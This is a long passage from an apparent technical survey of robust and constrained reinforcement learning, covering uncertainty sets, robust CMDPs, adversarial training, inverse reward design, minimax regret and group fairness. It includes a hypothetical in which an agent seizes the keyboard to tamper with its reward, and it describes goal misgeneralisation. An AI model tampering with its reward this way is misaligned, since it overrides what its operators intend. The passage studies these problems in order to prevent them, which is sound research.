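The game is hard to solve for an arbitrary uncertainty set, where even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof in which finding the opponent's best choice would determine whether a network has a closed route that visits every point once, which is an NP-hard problem.

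The best policy may also need a memory. Suppose an agent keeps returning to a pair of doors, only one of which leads to a reward. The environment chooses that door once and never changes it. A policy that ignores the past can do no better than choose at random, so it finds the reward on half its visits. With a memory, the agent chooses at random once and then knows the right door. In Grand-Clément's version, the return at γ = 0.9 is about 2.4 without a memory and 4.3 with one.

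### Rectangularity and its price

The usual way to make the problem tractable is to assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular, which means that the opponent's choice in one place never restricts the choice in another. In the strictest version, (s,a)-rectangularity, the opponent chooses separately for every pair of state and action. The best worst-case value of each state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

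V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s,a) of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} p(s')V(s') ].

This equation differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in the minimum, where the opponent picks the worst distribution p over next states for each action. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for V converges to the solution, because each round multiplies the error by at most γ. There is then an optimal policy that needs no memory.

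However, the opponent can now combine conditions that never occur together. In the door example, the opponent can choose separately for each action and put the reward behind neither door, so every policy has a worst-case return of zero. A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, rules this out by letting the designer link the actions within one state, but different states remain unlinked.

Suppose a drone has to fly east down one corridor and west down another. It gets through each corridor with probability 0.9 when the wind is behind it and 0.7 when the wind is against it. Whether the wind blows east or west, the drone completes both corridors with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Under either form of rectangularity, the opponent can turn the wind against the drone in both corridors, which lowers the probability to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The designer may then reject a good route because of wind conditions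 that cannot occur.

This pessimism is hard to avoid. Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that guarantees this kind of step-by-step solution.

### Limits that hold in every environment

A robust CMDP judges the return and every cost at their worst:

- maximise the minimum of J(π, P) over P in U
- subject to the maximum of J_Ci(π, P) over P in U being at most d_i, for every i.

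Suppose the designer of the fast-or-slow robot does not know how well the floor grips, and going fast may cost anything from 1 to 2. If the robot goes fast with probability p, its worst-case expected cost is 2p, so the limit of 0.2 allows p to be at most 0.1. The expected reward is then 4.6 instead of 5.2. If the cost turns out to be 1, the robot uses only half its limit and gives up 0.6 of reward unnecessarily.

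A robust limit protects against a wrong model, but it still averages over the random outcomes within each environment. A CVaR limit protects against unlucky outcomes when the model is right.

The floor may affect the reward too. Suppose that going fast gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 2 on a polished floor, but a reward of 7 and a cost of 1 on carpet, while going slow gives a reward of 4 and no cost on either. The polished floor is the worst case for cost and the carpet is the worst case for reward. The robust problem is to maximise 4 + 3p subject to 2p ≤ 0.2, which gives p = 0.1 and a guaranteed reward of 4.3. No single floor produces both the reward of 4.3 and the cost of 0.2.

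### Why a price on cost is no longer enough

In a single environment, the return minus ν times the cost is the return of an ordinary MDP, because the same state visits produce both the reward and the cost. In the example of the two floors, the return comes from the carpet and the cost from the polished floor. In a problem with many steps, the policy would visit different states on the two floors, so no single MDP has this combined score as its return.

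The usual proof that there is no duality gap therefore fails, and the 2025 counterexample mentioned earlier shows that a gap can exist. Early work on robust CMDPs by Russel and colleagues (2020), Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) and Wang and colleagues (2022) did not prove that the gap was zero. They all chose the Lagrange multiplier first, then looked for the best policy given that multiplier. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) review these methods and find that none came with a satisfactory guarantee of solving the original problem.

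They also prove that finding the right weight on the constraint might not help. Their example has two environments, one always the worst for the objective and the other always the worst for the constraint. If a policy always takes action 2, shifting some probability to action 1 improves the objective in one environment and worsens the constraint cost in the other by the same amount. The two gradients cancel, so a gradient method stops there, although always taking action 1 would give a better total. A slight change to the example makes this policy a strict local optimum. With γ = 0.9 and costs of at most 1 per step, the theorem gives a case where the locally optimal policy is worse than the best one by at least 1.7. For comparison, each discounted sum of costs can reach 10.

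### The epigraph search and its erratum

Kitamura and colleagues proposed to avoid the sum of gradients with the epigraph form, which turns the objective into one more limit. For a target return t, define

F_t(π) = max{ t − worst-case return, worst-case cost − d }.

When there are several limits, each has its own term. F_t is the largest term, the amount by which the policy misses the requirement it is furthest from meeting. If some policy has an F_t of zero or less, the target t is attainable within the limits. The algorithm's outer loop halves the range of possible targets on each pass, and its inner loop searches for the policy with the smallest F_t. Each inner step follows the gradient of the largest term alone, in the environment where that term is worst, so the algorithm doesn't have to add opposing gradients.

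For the robot on the two floors, F_t is the larger of t − 4 − 3p and 2p − 0.2. The search for t starts with a range from 4 to 7.

| Target t | Best p | Smallest F_t | Next target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 | lower |
| 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.18 | lower |
| 4.375 | 0.115 | 0.03 | lower |
| 4.188 | 0.078 | −0.045 | higher |
| 4.281 | 0.096 | −0.008 | higher |

The targets close in on 4.3 and the probabilities on 0.1, which is the correct answer.

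The 2024 paper presented this algorithm as the first guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP, but it now opens with an erratum that withdraws the guarantee. The proof that the inner loop cannot get stuck assumed that a min-max value stays the same when a set is replaced by its convex hull, which also contains every point between the set's members. This is false even for a set of two numbers. If one player must pick −1 or 1 and an opponent then multiplies it by any number from −1 to 1, the opponent can always make the product 1. The convex hull also lets the player pick 0, which makes the product 0 whatever the opponent does.

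The epigraph form is still correct, and the outer loop works whenever the inner loop finds the best policy. But Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that finding that policy is NP-hard in general. With several constraints, even deciding whether any policy meets them all is NP-hard, and (s,a)-rectangularity does not help. The opponent in the inner loop chooses which constraint to test as well as the environment, and that choice applies to every state at once. Adding constraints therefore removes the tractability that a rectangular set would otherwise provide.

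The 2026 paper also gives a small example without constraints, in which a gradient method gets stuck with only two possible environments. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, but small steps never lead away from the worse policy because the two environments require opposite changes. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also proves that searching for a deterministic policy can be NP-hard and gives an example of a local optimum among randomised policies.

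Gradient methods remain sound in some cases, such as when each policy has only one worst set of transition probabilities. This holds when only the costs are uncertain, for example when going fast may cost anything from 1 to 2. The designer can also enforce it by penalising the opponent for moving away from a reference model. But the proven bound on the number of updates grows as 1/(1 − γ)^18, which is 10^36 at γ = 0.99, so it offers no practical assurance.

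The epigraph method did well in the 2024 experiments despite the failed proof. The tests used small random problems with five limits and ten seeds. One setting had five possible environments, another had an uncertainty set built from KL divergence, and the third was an ordinary CMDP. The method quickly found feasible policies with a low objective cost in all three. The Lagrangian method failed to find a feasible policy in the KL setting, and averaging its policies failed with five environments. These results suggest that bad local optima may be uncommon in random problems, but a designer cannot tell whether a particular problem has one.

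### Training against an adversary

Nobody can list the transition probabilities for a robot with a neural network policy, so an exact search for the worst ones is impossible. Adversarial training replaces the exact opponent with one that also learns. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) trained a second network to push simulated robots off balance. They alternated between improving the robot's policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed policy. This approximates the max-min problem, with the forces available to the adversary as the uncertainty set. A weak adversary makes the approximation worse and the policy look safer than it is.

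Recent work on constrained agents has mostly attacked the agent's observations and left the dynamics unchanged. The policy acts on a slightly false reading of the state, as it might with a faulty sensor. In *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the false readings are temporally coupled. Each error must stay close to the previous one, but the permitted change grows with the size of past errors, so the attack can drift further from the truth without a suspicious jump.

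Xu and colleagues do not train an adversary. For each state, they calculate which actions the policy might take if its reading were wrong by up to a set amount, then learn a worst-case cost

Q_C(s,a) = C(s,a) + γ E[ max over a' of Q_C(s',a') ],

where a' ranges over those possible actions. (Their training formula has a minimum in place of this maximum, presumably a misprint.) The limit applies to this estimate instead of the ordinary expected cost. Two further constraints keep rewards from being strongly correlated over time and from changing abruptly in their spread, to make them harder for an attacker to predict. A PID-controlled Lagrangian method does the training.

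The tests used a ball and a car on two tasks. In Circle, the robot moves around a circle and must avoid a danger zone. In Run, it must stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. The comparison included a policy without robust training and one trained against an attacker that tries only to raise cost and does not couple its errors over time. Each entry is an average cost from 50 episodes and ten seeds.

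| Task | Cost attack: trained against it | Cost attack: TCRL | Coupled attack: no robust training | Coupled attack: trained against cost attack | Coupled attack: TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.58 | 15.56 | 75.44 | 25.32 | 3.84 |
| Ball-Run | 4.58 | 6.62 | 241.54 | 29.32 | 1.56 |
| Car-Circle | 2.74 | 7.58 | 2.72 | 2.80 | 2.38 |
| Car-Run | 0.44 | 0.72 | 30.78 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The policy trained against the cost attack has the lowest cost under that attack in all four tasks, and TCRL, which was trained against the coupled attack, has the lowest cost under that one. On Ball-Run, switching from the cost attack to the coupled attack raises the first policy's cost from 4.58 to 29.32. Much of TCRL's safety comes from its worst-case cost estimate, since removing the estimate raised TCRL's cost on Ball-Run from 1.56 to 27.6.

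The paper describes its largest improvement as a reduction of 19,078 per cent. This figure is the difference between a comparison method's cost of 34.52 and TCRL's 0.18, divided by 0.18. The usual calculation, which divides by the comparison method's cost, gives a reduction of 99.5 per cent.

A more serious problem is that TCRL earned a higher average reward under the coupled attack than under no attack in all four tasks. On Car-Run, it earned 900 under attack and 760 without. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the policy's defensive style. But the attacker's aim was to lower reward and raise cost, with more weight on reward, and it could have served that aim better by leaving the readings unchanged, which it was allowed to do. The tests therefore did not find the worst case, and the true worst-case costs may be higher than those in the table.

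### Robustness as a constraint

The methods described so far limit the worst-case cost. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead constrain the worst-case return and use no separate safety cost. The policy maximises its normal return while keeping its return under attack above a floor.

Their analysis starts from CPO's Theorem 1. A policy that acts on false readings behaves like a different policy in the true environment, so a bound on the difference between two policies also limits the damage from an attack:

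J(π) − J(π_att) ≤ 2R_max/(1 − γ)² · E[D_TV(π‖π_att)],

where π_att is the policy under the worst attack, R_max is the largest reward in one step, and the average is over the states that π visits. The bound is as loose as CPO's. At γ = 0.99, it is informative only if the average total variation is below 0.01.

Earlier methods added a robustness penalty with a fixed weight, which researchers chose by trying many values. Andam and colleagues treat that weight as a constraint multiplier and adjust it during training. In two of the three versions of their method, the designer sets the largest acceptable loss under attack as a share of the current return. Their code estimates the constants in the bounds from recorded runs and rescales the gradients, so the theoretical guarantee does not apply to the trained policies.

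The tests used three simulated running robots. Each policy faced 2,328 attackers of three kinds, far more than the 30 to 216 in earlier work. The table shows the lowest return across the three kinds of attacker. SA is the earlier method that penalises differences between normal and attacked behaviour, and Radial is another that trains on a pessimistic version of the usual objective. RaC ("robustness as a constraint") marks the versions with a learned multiplier.

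| Task | SA | RaC-SA | Radial + SA | RaC-Radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,796 | 4,802 | 4,614 | 3,728 |
| Hopper | 1,129 | 1,074 | 1,054 | 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 401 | 3,866 | 3,977 | 4,644 |

A constrained method has the best result on every task, but which one varies by task. RaC-Radial does worse than its fixed-weight counterpart on HalfCheetah. The third version, which requires that the worst-case return never fall from one update to the next, reached only 1,603 on Walker2d, while the closest fixed-weight method reached 4,444.

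The acceptable loss set for training was also only a rough guide to the loss under attack. The RaC-Radial policy for Hopper trained with a tolerance of 20 per cent, but its return fell from 2,617 without an attack to 1,487 under the strongest one, a loss of 43 per cent. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the tolerance applies to discounted returns during training. Even so, designers should not treat the tolerance as a guarantee about the finished policy. Checking a policy also takes a lot of computing time. The full set of attackers for one method on one task took about 1,382 processor-hours.

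### Who draws the boundary

The designer has to choose the uncertainty set, and the policy's protection depends on that choice. With p = 0.1, the fast-or-slow robot is safe for any cost of going fast up to 2. If the true cost is 3, its expected cost is 0.3, which is 50% above the limit. Allowing for costs up to 4 lowers p to 0.05 and the reward to 4.3. Optimisation can find the best policy for either range, but it cannot determine which range is right.

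When the set comes from data, it can carry a statistical guarantee. Grand-Clément notes that the true return is at least as high as the worst-case return with a probability no lower than the probability that the set contains the true environment. The same applies to cost, so if a policy meets the cost limit in the worst case, a designer who is 95 per cent sure that the set contains the true environment can be at least 95 per cent sure that the policy will meet the limit there.

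A rectangular uncertainty set combines a separate set for each pair of state and action, and all of these must contain the truth at once. Suppose there are 100 pairs, with independent data for each. If each separate set contains the truth with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them do is only about 0.006. To raise this to 0.95, each set needs a probability of about 0.9995, which requires much wider sets and leads to a more cautious policy.

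The shape of the set matters as much as its size. A common choice is every distribution p whose KL divergence from the simulator's distribution P, D_KL(p ‖ P), is below a fixed bound. This divergence is infinite if p allows a transition that has zero probability under P, so even a very large set of this kind excludes any event missing from the simulator, such as a leg breaking off. Another choice, R-contamination, lets the opponent replace the simulator's transition with any other in a fraction R of steps. This set includes a broken leg, but it also lets the opponent send the robot from any state straight to the worst one in the model.

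The robot has to adapt to a change that nobody listed once it happens. Coursey and colleagues tested this by removing a leg from a simulated cheetah, restoring it, and removing another, while training continued. CPO had a total cost of 496 per period, compared with 7,368 for unconstrained PPO. But when an earlier condition returned, CPO had lost about 59 per cent of the reward it had gained there, compared with 28 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO's low cost is weak evidence of safe adaptation, because the only limit was on speed and a cheetah that runs badly seldom exceeds it.

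A harder test used a robot arm that had to work around a full coffee mug, and the changes were new tasks, such as closing a drawer after turning off a tap. CPO succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts, but its cost for tilting the mug was still about 61 per cent of unconstrained PPO's. PPO-Lagrangian had a somewhat lower cost but succeeded in only 12 per cent of attempts. The costs varied so much between runs and tasks that the methods' ranking by cost is uncertain, but none of the constrained methods both completed the tasks reliably and kept the mug upright.

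## Guarding against a wrong reading of the reward

An uncertainty set can contain possible rewards as well as possible environments. A designer usually tests a written reward in a few situations, and it may differ from the intended reward in others. Hand-written costs have the same weakness. An agent can allow for this by considering several readings of the reward and choosing behaviour that does tolerably well under all of them.

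### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats the written reward, which it calls a proxy, as an observation about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, so the proxy gives information about the intended reward only for situations that occur there.

Let w·φ be the intended reward for a run, where φ counts features such as the number of grass cells crossed and w holds the value of each feature. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that a proxy produces in training. The probability that the designer writes this proxy is then

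P(proxy | w) = exp(k w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where k measures how reliable the designer is, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Multiplying by the prior probability of w and rescaling gives the probability that w is the intended reward.

Suppose a robot can reach its target over dirt or, more quickly, over grass, and the designer writes a proxy reward that sends it over dirt. If grass matters, the dirt route is worth 2 and the grass route 0. If grass doesn't matter, the dirt route is worth 0 and the grass route 1. With k = 2 and only these two behaviours available, the designer would write the dirt proxy with probability 0.98 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the robot should now be 89 per cent sure that grass matters.

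Now suppose a lava cell may be worth 5, 0 or −5. The training environment has no lava, so the robot never touches any, whichever proxy it is given. The value of lava therefore cancels out of the formula, and its three possible values stay as likely as they were before. The robot has learned about grass but nothing about lava, even if the proxy gives lava a value of zero.

Z(w) is difficult to compute because each proxy in the sum requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it with a random sample of proxies. Alternatively, they treat the proxy's training behaviour as k expert demonstrations and apply a standard method for inferring rewards from them.

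### Planning with an uncertain reward

Suppose a shortcut crosses two lava cells and saves time worth 3. Compared with the long way round, it is worth 13, 3 or −7, depending on the value of lava. The average is 3, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. This gives the same result as planning with the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample a set of possible weights and choose the route with the best worst-case result across the set, which here is the long way round.

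The worst case can apply to a whole run or to each step separately. Taking it at each step is more cautious, for the same reason that a rectangular uncertainty set is. It was also more reliable in the paper's tests. The whole-run version needs a single set of weights in the limited sample to capture the danger of every kind of cell.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can change which route has the best worst case. If the starting state's reward is always set to zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when the rewards are very uncertain. Comparing each route's features with the average features seen in training worked best, probably because the training and test maps were similar.

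The experiments used a small grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps had 5 per cent lava. In the simple versions, the robot had a direct indicator for each type of terrain. In one of these, one sensor registered lava as grass and another registered it as the target, so a robot that relied on the second sensor would head for the lava. In the harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell and had no purpose-built indicator for lava.

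The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in the simple versions. In the harder version with a reward fitted to the raw numbers, it avoided lava more often than a robot that took its reward literally. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could label lava as the target. The experiment counted only runs that touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method also avoids a giant pot of gold, for the same reason that it avoids lava.

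### A pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies worst-case choice to complete models of the world. Each model predicts both observations and rewards, so two models can make the same predictions about every physical event but differ on what produces reward.

The agent ranks its models by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their total probability exceeds a fraction β. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and β = 0.95, it keeps the first three. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case return across these models. The agent lets a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, act in its place when the mentor would do much better under a model drawn from the agent's beliefs, or when the agent's own worst-case value is zero.

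The guarantee covers events that have never happened before. Take some event E, and consider a model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth. If the agent keeps it in its set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

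(1 − β) / w_E,

where w_E is the model's starting probability. The designer doesn't need to describe E or know that it is possible. But if w_E is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start can raise the probability of the true world, and w_E along with it.

The theorem applies equally to harmful and welcome events. A very pessimistic agent in a laboratory would be as reluctant to produce the first cure for a disease as to cause the first explosion, if the corresponding models were equally likely. Once the mentor has caused an event and rewards continue, the agent can discard the model that predicted they would stop.

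Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected return eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the chance that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. If heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5 and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. However, the theorem doesn't limit how much reward is lost before the agent reaches the mentor's level, and the paper has no experiments that measure this loss. The paper argues only informally that the agent could greatly outperform a human mentor. The agent can be computed only with very simple classes of models, and the class must include the true world.

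One informal argument for pessimism is that it can deter an agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose reward depends on the number typed at a keyboard under one model and on the operators' satisfaction under another. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the keyboard model and 0.1 under the satisfaction model, while honest work is worth 0.6 under both. An agent that gives the keyboard model a probability of 0.7 values seizing the keyboard at 0.73 in expectation, so it prefers that to working. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models values seizing the keyboard at 0.1, so it does the work. Cohen and Hutter use this kind of reasoning to motivate pessimism but say that it does not settle the matter.

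### Expected value, maximin and regret

The next example has three options and two possible readings of the reward, X and Y. An option's regret is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available under the same reading.

| Option | Payoff under X | Payoff under Y | Average at equal odds | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
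| C | 8 | 1.5 | 4.75 | 1.5 | 2 |

If X and Y are equally likely, A has the highest expected payoff. Under maximin, the best choice is B, which pays 3 under either reading. Under minimax regret, it is C, which falls short of the best payoff by 2 under X and by 1.5 under Y. If the agent may randomise, choosing C with probability 6/7 and A with probability 1/7 lowers the largest expected regret to about 1.7. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trace the rule of treating outcomes as equally likely to Laplace, maximin to Abraham Wald and minimax regret to Leonard Savage.

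Maximin tends towards inaction when the set of readings is wide. Suppose that doing nothing always has a reward of 0, and that every action has a negative reward under at least one reading. Maximin then favours doing nothing, however high the rewards for acting are under the other readings. Minimax regret counts a missed gain as a loss, so doing nothing has a regret of 10 under any reading where the best action has a reward of 10.

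Minimax regret is also unaffected by readings under which the choice makes no difference. If we add a reading under which A, B and C all have a payoff of 0, every option's lowest payoff becomes 0, so maximin ranks them equally. The largest regrets stay the same, so minimax regret still selects C.

However, a low regret doesn't make an option safe. If any payoff below 2 means a serious accident, C is the wrong choice. The ranking can also depend on an option that nobody would take. For example, adding an option D that pays 0 under X and 9 under Y raises the best payoff under Y from 3 to 9, and the minimax-regret choice changes from C to B. This happens even though D's own largest regret is 10, the worst of the four.

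Both rules also need a common scale for the two readings. Multiplying every payoff under Y by ten reverses their choices, so that maximin favours C and minimax regret favours B. Adding a constant to every payoff under Y can change only the maximin choice, because regret compares payoffs within one reading. One reference point that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried is a smoothed version of the best reward attainable under each set of weights. Subtracting it makes the worst-case plan roughly minimise the largest regret.

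### Regret in the choice of training environments

Dennis and colleagues used regret to choose the environments in which an agent trains. The designer supplies a simulation with some features left open, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm fills them in. With a maximin objective, an adversary picks the layout that gives the agent the lowest reward. The easiest way to do this is to wall off the goal, but the agent learns nothing from such a maze.

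Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three networks. An adversary builds a maze, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each try it several times. The estimated regret is

antagonist's best reward − protagonist's average reward.

Training pushes the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number and the protagonist to lower it. The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. If faster solutions get more reward, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

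In theory, if the protagonist can't improve against the other two, and they can't jointly improve against the protagonist, the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy. Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and the gap between success and failure is larger than the differences among successes or among failures. However, training with several networks may never reach the point where neither side can improve.

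The protagonists were tested on hand-designed mazes, with ten trials for each of five seeds. Those trained with PAIRED solved the maze called Labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and Maze in 18 per cent. Those trained with maximin solved Labyrinth in 10 per cent of trials and never solved Maze, and those trained on random layouts solved neither. In a separate test, an adversary pushed on the joints of a hopping robot. Once the maximin adversary could use its full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

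### When an agent learns the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that the designer wrote correctly. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. A policy that runs to the corner earns almost as much reward as one that looks for the cheese, but it fails when the cheese is elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal.

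*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) compares how far two training objectives allow this. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1 per cent of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner. A policy that always goes to the corner then has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can therefore produce this policy, which may get a return of 0 if the cheese is always elsewhere.

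Under minimax regret, the adversary can concentrate on the rare mazes where the corner policy fails, so that policy's regret may be as high as 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within 0.01 of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within 0.01 of the best return for every mixture of mazes in the set. The result depends on the policy observing the whole maze, which makes it possible for a single policy to be optimal in every maze. If part of the maze is hidden, the bound must also include the regret that no policy can avoid.

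The experiments used three grid-worlds. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in ordinary training mazes, so a policy may learn to collect them for their own sake. The share of mazes that expose the wrong goal ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with separate tests at zero and 100 per cent.

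Training on random mazes produced the wrong goal until the share of mazes that exposed it reached about 10 per cent in the corner and chest tasks and 1 per cent in the dish task. The regret-based methods store mazes with high estimated regret and train on those. In the corner task, all of them learned the right goal at 1 per cent. A method called ACCEL also makes altered copies of stored mazes. When it had the exact regret for each maze, it was robust in all three tasks even at one maze in 100,000. If its alterations could move the cheese, it succeeded even when the original training mazes never exposed the wrong goal.

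The same methods failed when the adversary minimised reward instead of maximising regret. For most training mixtures in the corner task, about 80 per cent of the stored mazes were impossible to solve, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary mazes. The policies did badly even with the cheese in its usual place.

### Estimating regret

Calculating exact regret requires the best possible return, which the researchers could compute only because the mazes were small. PAIRED uses its antagonist's return instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried the highest return that any policy had achieved on the same maze during training. Both substitutes can be far below the best possible return. For example, if the best possible return is 1 but the antagonist earns 0.2 and the protagonist earns 0.1, the estimated regret is 0.1, while the true regret is 0.9.

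This problem appeared in the chest task. Mazes that exposed the wrong goal had few chests, so the agent seldom earned a high return there by chance, and the estimated regret for those mazes stayed low. ACCEL did worse with this estimate than training on random mazes did.

Luck can cause the opposite error by making the estimated regret too high. If every policy wins a game half the time, the best of several attempts is usually a win and the average score is 0.5. The estimated regret is then about 0.5 although the true regret is zero, and the adversary may waste training on games of chance.

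Later work confirms that estimating regret is a weak point. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that existing estimates fail to identify challenging environments, and that the problem worsens as environments grow. Their own estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, did better in their tests.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a difficulty that better estimates would not remove. Suppose hidden information makes a regret of 0.5 unavoidable in one maze, while the agent could still reduce its regret of 0.3 in another. The adversary keeps choosing the first maze because its regret is higher, and learning stops. The paper refines the objective so that the agent continues to improve elsewhere without increasing its worst-case regret,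 and in the experiments learning did continue.

### When the set leaves out the true objective

None of these guarantees covers an objective outside the set. If the intended reward is a third reading under which C receives −50, C still ranks first in the table. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. In their example, a robot knows each terrain only by its colour values and assumes that reward is a weighted sum of them, so probably no set of weights would describe what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows more general rewards if the agent can approximate their probabilities, but somebody still has to choose the prior.

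Regret-based training depends even more directly on the written reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the rare mazes that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, though they acknowledge that a designer may well have made mistakes there. If the reward is wrong in those mazes, the adversary gives the agent extra practice at the wrong behaviour. They suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain in these cases, much as inverse reward design does.

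As with uncertain environments, widening the set of possible reward functions reduces reward under maximin, and it can also raise the lowest achievable regret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential. But an agent that uses its own models to decide when to ask, as Cohen and Hutter's does, may not ask when all of those models are wrong in the same way.

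## Protecting the worst-off group

A system that serves several groups of people can have a good average result but a bad result for one group. Minimax fairness applies worst-case choice to groups by selecting the model with the smallest worst-group loss, which is the average loss of the group that fares worst. Every group's result is real, whereas at most one of the readings an agent considers for its reward is right.

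### Average, worst group and equality

Suppose 80 per cent of a speech recogniser's users belong to a majority group and 20 per cent to a minority group, and its developer can choose among three models. A group's loss is the share of its requests that the model gets wrong.

| Model | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.180 | 0.50 |
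| Y | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.194 | 0.25 |
| Z | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.30 |

A developer who minimises the average loss chooses X, although it fails the minority half the time. One who minimises the worst-group loss chooses Y. One who requires equal losses has to choose Z, even though both groups do better under Y.

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, prove that an equal-loss model is never better for any group than the minimax model. If a policymaker requires equality, they suggest starting from the minimax model and deliberately raising the loss of the better-off groups. Raising the majority's loss under Y equalises the losses at 0.25, which is still lower than the loss under Z. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) proves that an equal-loss model is also minimax optimal if no other model lowers every group's loss at once.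 Z does not meet this condition, because Y lowers both groups' losses.

The same pattern appears in real data. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) predicted whether people arrested in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years, with groups defined by race and by sex, in *Minimax Group Fairness*. Their minimax model had a worst-group error of about 0.325 and errors as low as 0.295 for other groups. Equalising the errors instead raised every group's error to between 0.38 and 0.39, so every group was worse off. These errors were measured on the training data, so they show what each method optimised more reliably than how well it would predict for new people.

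### Rawls and Harsanyi

Minimax fairness comes from an argument in political philosophy. John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a veil of ignorance, where they know general facts about psychology and economics but nothing about their own characteristics or circumstances (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). He argued that they would reason by maximin and adopt the difference principle, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible.

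John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions and that people behind the veil should maximise expected utility. Someone equally likely to be any of the speech recogniser's users expects a loss of 0.180 under X and 0.194 under Y, and so prefers X. A fourth model, V, with losses of 0.01 for the majority and 0.26 for the minority, illustrates the charge of absurdity. Minimax still selects Y, although the majority's loss is 0.17 higher under Y than under V and the minority's is only 0.01 lower.

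*The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* says that much of the dispute is about whether Rawls can plausibly deny people behind the veil any probabilities about who they will be. A developer usually has a rough idea of the group sizes, so ignorance is a weak reason for minimax in machine learning. A developer who chooses minimax needs a different reason, such as the view that people who are badly served have a stronger claim to improvement. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but regards the sum of everyone's welfare as only one of many functions that morality might tell us to maximise.

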